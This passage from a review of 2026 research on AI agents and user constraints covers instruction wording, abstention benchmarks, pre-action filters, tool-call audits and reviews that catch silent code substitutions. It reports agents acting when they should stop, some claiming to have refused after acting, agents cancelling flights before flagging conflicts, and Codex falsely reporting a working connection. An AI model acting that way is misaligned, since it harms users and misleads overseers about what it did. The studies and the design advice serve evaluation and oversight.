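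The advantage of positive wording was larger when models had to use a given word exactly once. Six models succeeded 77.4% of the time with a positive instruction, 55.3% with a ban and 44.3% with "avoid". In a slightly larger group, the share of answers that left the word out rose from 22.8% to 58.9% with "avoid". Models seem to have treated a limit on how often to use the word as a ban on it. But the order reversed when models had to produce JSON with certain fields and no other text. The positive wording scored 13.1%, the ban 16.1% and "avoid" 20.6%.

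The best wording also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the positive length rule but fifth with "no word count except". Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first with that second wording. A developer who has settled on a model should therefore test the wordings on it.

These results support writing "Use oat milk" instead of "Avoid any milk other than oat", but they don't show that "no onions" needs rewording. Every rule in the table requires one particular length, whereas "no onions" rules out only one topping. A positive version would have to list every permitted topping, and might omit one. Rewording can also drop an exception, as happened when the small model turned "any food except the chips" into "any food".

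Rana advises against naming the forbidden thing, and his data offer some support for this. Banning a word had raised its probability in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes. But he didn't test the advice, and the Taboo results are evidence against it.

### Stopping to ask

Asking the user a question can clear up what they meant before the agent makes a mistake. A separate step for asking questions helped agents in *iPrefBench*, but a user can also approve the wrong action, as in the earbud exchange. Questions and requests for approval both work only if the agent stops at the right moment.

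In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents refuse or ask when acting would be wrong. They built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other task differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as missing information, two contradictory requirements or a tool that fails, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

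Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, passing 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. The gap was widest for contradictory requirements, at 90% and 41%, the category closest to a burger order whose exceptions clash. Skill at completing tasks didn't help models much with stopping when they should. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, passed 91.7% of the tasks it should have carried out but 43.6% of those where it should have stopped.

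In 19.7% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it went ahead without objecting. In 17.8%, it held back but never clearly refused or asked, which does no damage but leaves the user uninformed. In the remaining failures, 2.6% of these runs, it acted and then claimed to have refused. Given one request to cancel and rebook a flight, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking conditions contradicted each other.

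In some tasks, the problem appeared only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent carried on after a tool result had shown it the problem. An agent's own judgment is therefore a weak safeguard against overriding a rule. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian to have a checkpoint in front of the tools decide whether a call goes ahead, instead of the agent. The checkpoint would block a call when information, verification or authority is missing, and send the agent to ask, check or hand over the task. *AGENTABSTAIN* didn't test such a checkpoint.

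Language models generated the simulated tasks and software, though three human reviewers each rated at least 94% of a sample as well designed. GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, judged the agents' replies. For tasks that change something, a program also checked which tools the agent had called.

### Testing the final basket

A filter is a program that inspects an action before it takes effect. For the burger order, with salad in stock and no nuts in the dressing, it needs a set of required items, R = {burger, salad}, and a set of exclusions, E = {onions, fries}. Let B be everything the customer would receive, after subtracting removed ingredients. The order passes if

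R ⊆ B and B ∩ E = ∅.

The first condition stops an empty basket from passing. The second rejects a burger that still has its usual onions, whatever the agent has told the customer. If the dressing does contain nuts, the fries and the salad swap sets.

The program has to work out B from the menu. A search for forbidden words would reject a correct order because its `remove` field names the onions, and would pass an order for "usual burger" that comes with onions.

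Huang, Beygi and colleagues (2026), in *MACS*, built a shopping assistant for laptops and accessories along these lines. A language model reads the request and records its limits, such as a maximum price or an unwanted brand. An ordinary program then turns them into conditions in a database query, for example

`price <= 1000 AND brand NOT ILIKE '%HP%'`,

where the second half drops any product whose brand field contains "HP". A second filter checks the titles of the products that come back. Huang and colleagues added it because some catalogue entries have "New" or "Recertified" in the brand field instead of the manufacturer's name, and the query alone would let those through. If fewer than three products match, the system relaxes less important requirements and says so, but it never relaxes a brand exclusion or a price limit.

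The full system received 19 requests with brand limits, and every product it suggested met those limits. When the researchers removed the database conditions, the brand score fell from 1.000 to 0.684. This is the clearest measured gain from a filter in these studies, though the requests were few and their exclusions simple ("no HP, no Acer").

The comparison with plain language models provides less evidence about brand exclusions. *MACS* passed 87.1% of 140 single requests, against 72.1% for GPT-4o mini and 68.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. However, only six of the requests used to compare brand compliance contained an exclusion. GPT-4o mini broke none of these exclusions and Gemini broke one. Both models also received product lists prepared by the *MACS* search, which made errors less likely.

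Results in longer conversations were mixed. In one script, the customer lifted an earlier exclusion ("actually HP is fine"), and *MACS* passed all five attempts, GPT-4o mini passed one and Gemini passed none. In another, the assistant only had to keep excluding a brand, and *MACS* passed one attempt in five while the other two passed two each. *MACS* recorded no broken constraint in any conversation, so its poor result on the second script seems to come from the language model that judged the replies.

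*MACS* also keeps a record of the customer's current limits. When the researchers cleared this record after every turn, success fell from 100% to zero in two scripts, one that built up requirements over four turns and one that replaced a budget. The script that lifted an exclusion still passed every time, although the paper elsewhere attributes that result to the record too.

Because the assistant can reach products only through the filter, a listed exclusion still applies if the language model forgets it or would ignore it. But the filter can't correct a wrong exclusion list. If the model reads "no peppers or onions" as ruling out only the peppers, then E contains only peppers, and the filter will approve a pizza with onions every time. The compiled rules that Simpson and colleagues proposed for legal decisions have the same limit. A developer could look for such errors by testing the extraction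 step alone, entering the order with and without "or onions" and checking that the list changes, but Huang and colleagues didn't run this paired test.

A filter that reports why it rejected an order also lets the agent try again. This feedback helped some models in *CCTU* much more than others, so the filter still has to check the second attempt.

### Checking the order of tool calls

Other checks examine the record of what the agent did after it has finished. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe AgentPex, a tool that first has a language model extract rules from the agent's standing instructions. Some of those rules forbid one tool call from following another. AgentPex stores each as a pair of tools and leaves the checking to ordinary code. If F is the set of forbidden pairs and c₁, c₂, ... are the agent's calls, the code reports a violation when

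(cᵢ, cᵢ₊₁) ∈ F for some i.

Suppose a restaurant's rules say never to call `charge_card` after `cancel_order`. The code compares only neighbouring calls, so it catches a violation when one call directly follows the other but misses it if the agent looks up an address in between. It also ignores the contents of a call, so it treats a burger with onions and a burger without them as the same.

Sharma and colleagues do not report accuracy, miss rates or false-alarm rates for this detector. Their figures are for a companion check, in which GPT-5 mini judges whether the agent's replies and behaviour followed the extracted rules. Human reviewers looked at 13 violations it had reported and found no false alarms. They looked at only two cases it had passed, too few to estimate how many violations it misses.

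The researchers also tested whether a low score from this check predicts that a customer-service task failed. Flagging every task that scored below 65 out of 100 caught 48% of the failed tasks. A randomly chosen failed task scored lower than a randomly chosen successful one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These figures don't show how often the check misses broken rules, because a task can fail without any rule being broken.

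AgentPex found many violations that a check of the outcome misses. Of 58 tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had completed with a perfect score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. But the most common violation by far was sending the customer a message in the same step as a tool call, which rarely affects the result. AgentPex's term for such behaviour, "willful disobedience", is also stronger than the evidence supports. An agent that adds up two prices itself instead of using the required calculator may have deliberately ignored the rule or lost track of it, and the record of its calls would look the same either way.

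The extraction step is again a weak point. When the researchers compared ten extracted rules with the original instructions, nine were faithful and the tenth had lost its condition. If an "unless" rule lost its condition, the audit would report a violation whenever the agent correctly applied the exception.

### Finding unannounced substitutions

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can spot substitutions that nobody has mentioned. Their benchmark, *SilentSwap*, has 100 software projects, each with a document describing how the program should behave. They planted five changes in each project's code, such as accepting an answer with a similar meaning where the document requires an exact match. These were silent errors, like a valid ticket for the wrong burger, because the projects' own tests still passed.

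Three models then judged 50 projects with planted changes and 50 cases with nothing to report. They worked from either the ordinary files or an evidence map, which a program builds by linking related pieces of code to passages in the document.

| Model | Missed, files only | False alarms, files only | Missed, with map | False alarms, with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16% | 52% | 14% | 58% |
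| Kimi K3 | 14% | 38% | 12% | 22% |
| GLM-5.3 | 28% | 24% | 24% | 12% |

The map helped Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 mainly by reducing false alarms. Even the best of these rates would be a nuisance in practice, because half of the test cases contained changes and most real work presumably doesn't. Suppose one project in 20 contains an unannounced substitution. With the map, the share of GLM-5.3's alarms that are justified would be

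(0.05 × 0.76) / (0.05 × 0.76 + 0.95 × 0.12) = 25%,

and for GPT-5.6 Luna it would be about 7%. The miss rates may also be too favourable, since each altered project had five changes and noticing one was enough.

Models had more trouble saying what had changed. In the main test, they were told that every project contained exactly five substitutions. GLM-5.3 with the map scored 0.61 out of 1 for finding the responsible code and 0.71 for explaining the change, while Luna scored 0.33 and 0.29. According to one of the two judges, the relevant code was already in view in 69–77% of the cases where a model failed to find it, depending on the model. Showing these models more of the project would therefore fix only a minority of their misses.

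A review of this kind can also correct a false report. Sun and colleagues had the coding agent Codex do each of five research tasks twice, once with a review step and once without. In one task, the agent's connection checks had passed only because the program reused a stored response. Codex reported that the connection worked when there was no review, but said that the live connection remained unverified when there was one. One run of each kind per task is too few to measure the benefit of the review, so these cases only illustrate the idea.

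The reviewer in *SilentSwap* always had the complete original document. If a reviewer of a food order sees only a summary that left out "no onions", it won't flag the onions as an error.

### Combining the checks

None of these studies tested several checks together on one request, so the following is design advice. An ordering application could save the customer's exact words, have a model extract the required and excluded items, and show both lists to the customer before ordering. A filter could then check the basket against the lists just before payment, once the agent can no longer change it. Showing the lists lets the customer spot a missing exclusion, which the filter can't detect.

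The application should also generate the confirmation from the basket. "Burger without onions, salad, no fries" would then describe what the kitchen will receive, even if the agent would have described the order differently. A language model could check a sample of finished orders against the customers' original words. With false alarm rates like those in *SilentSwap*, a person should review the orders it flags rather than let the model cancel them.
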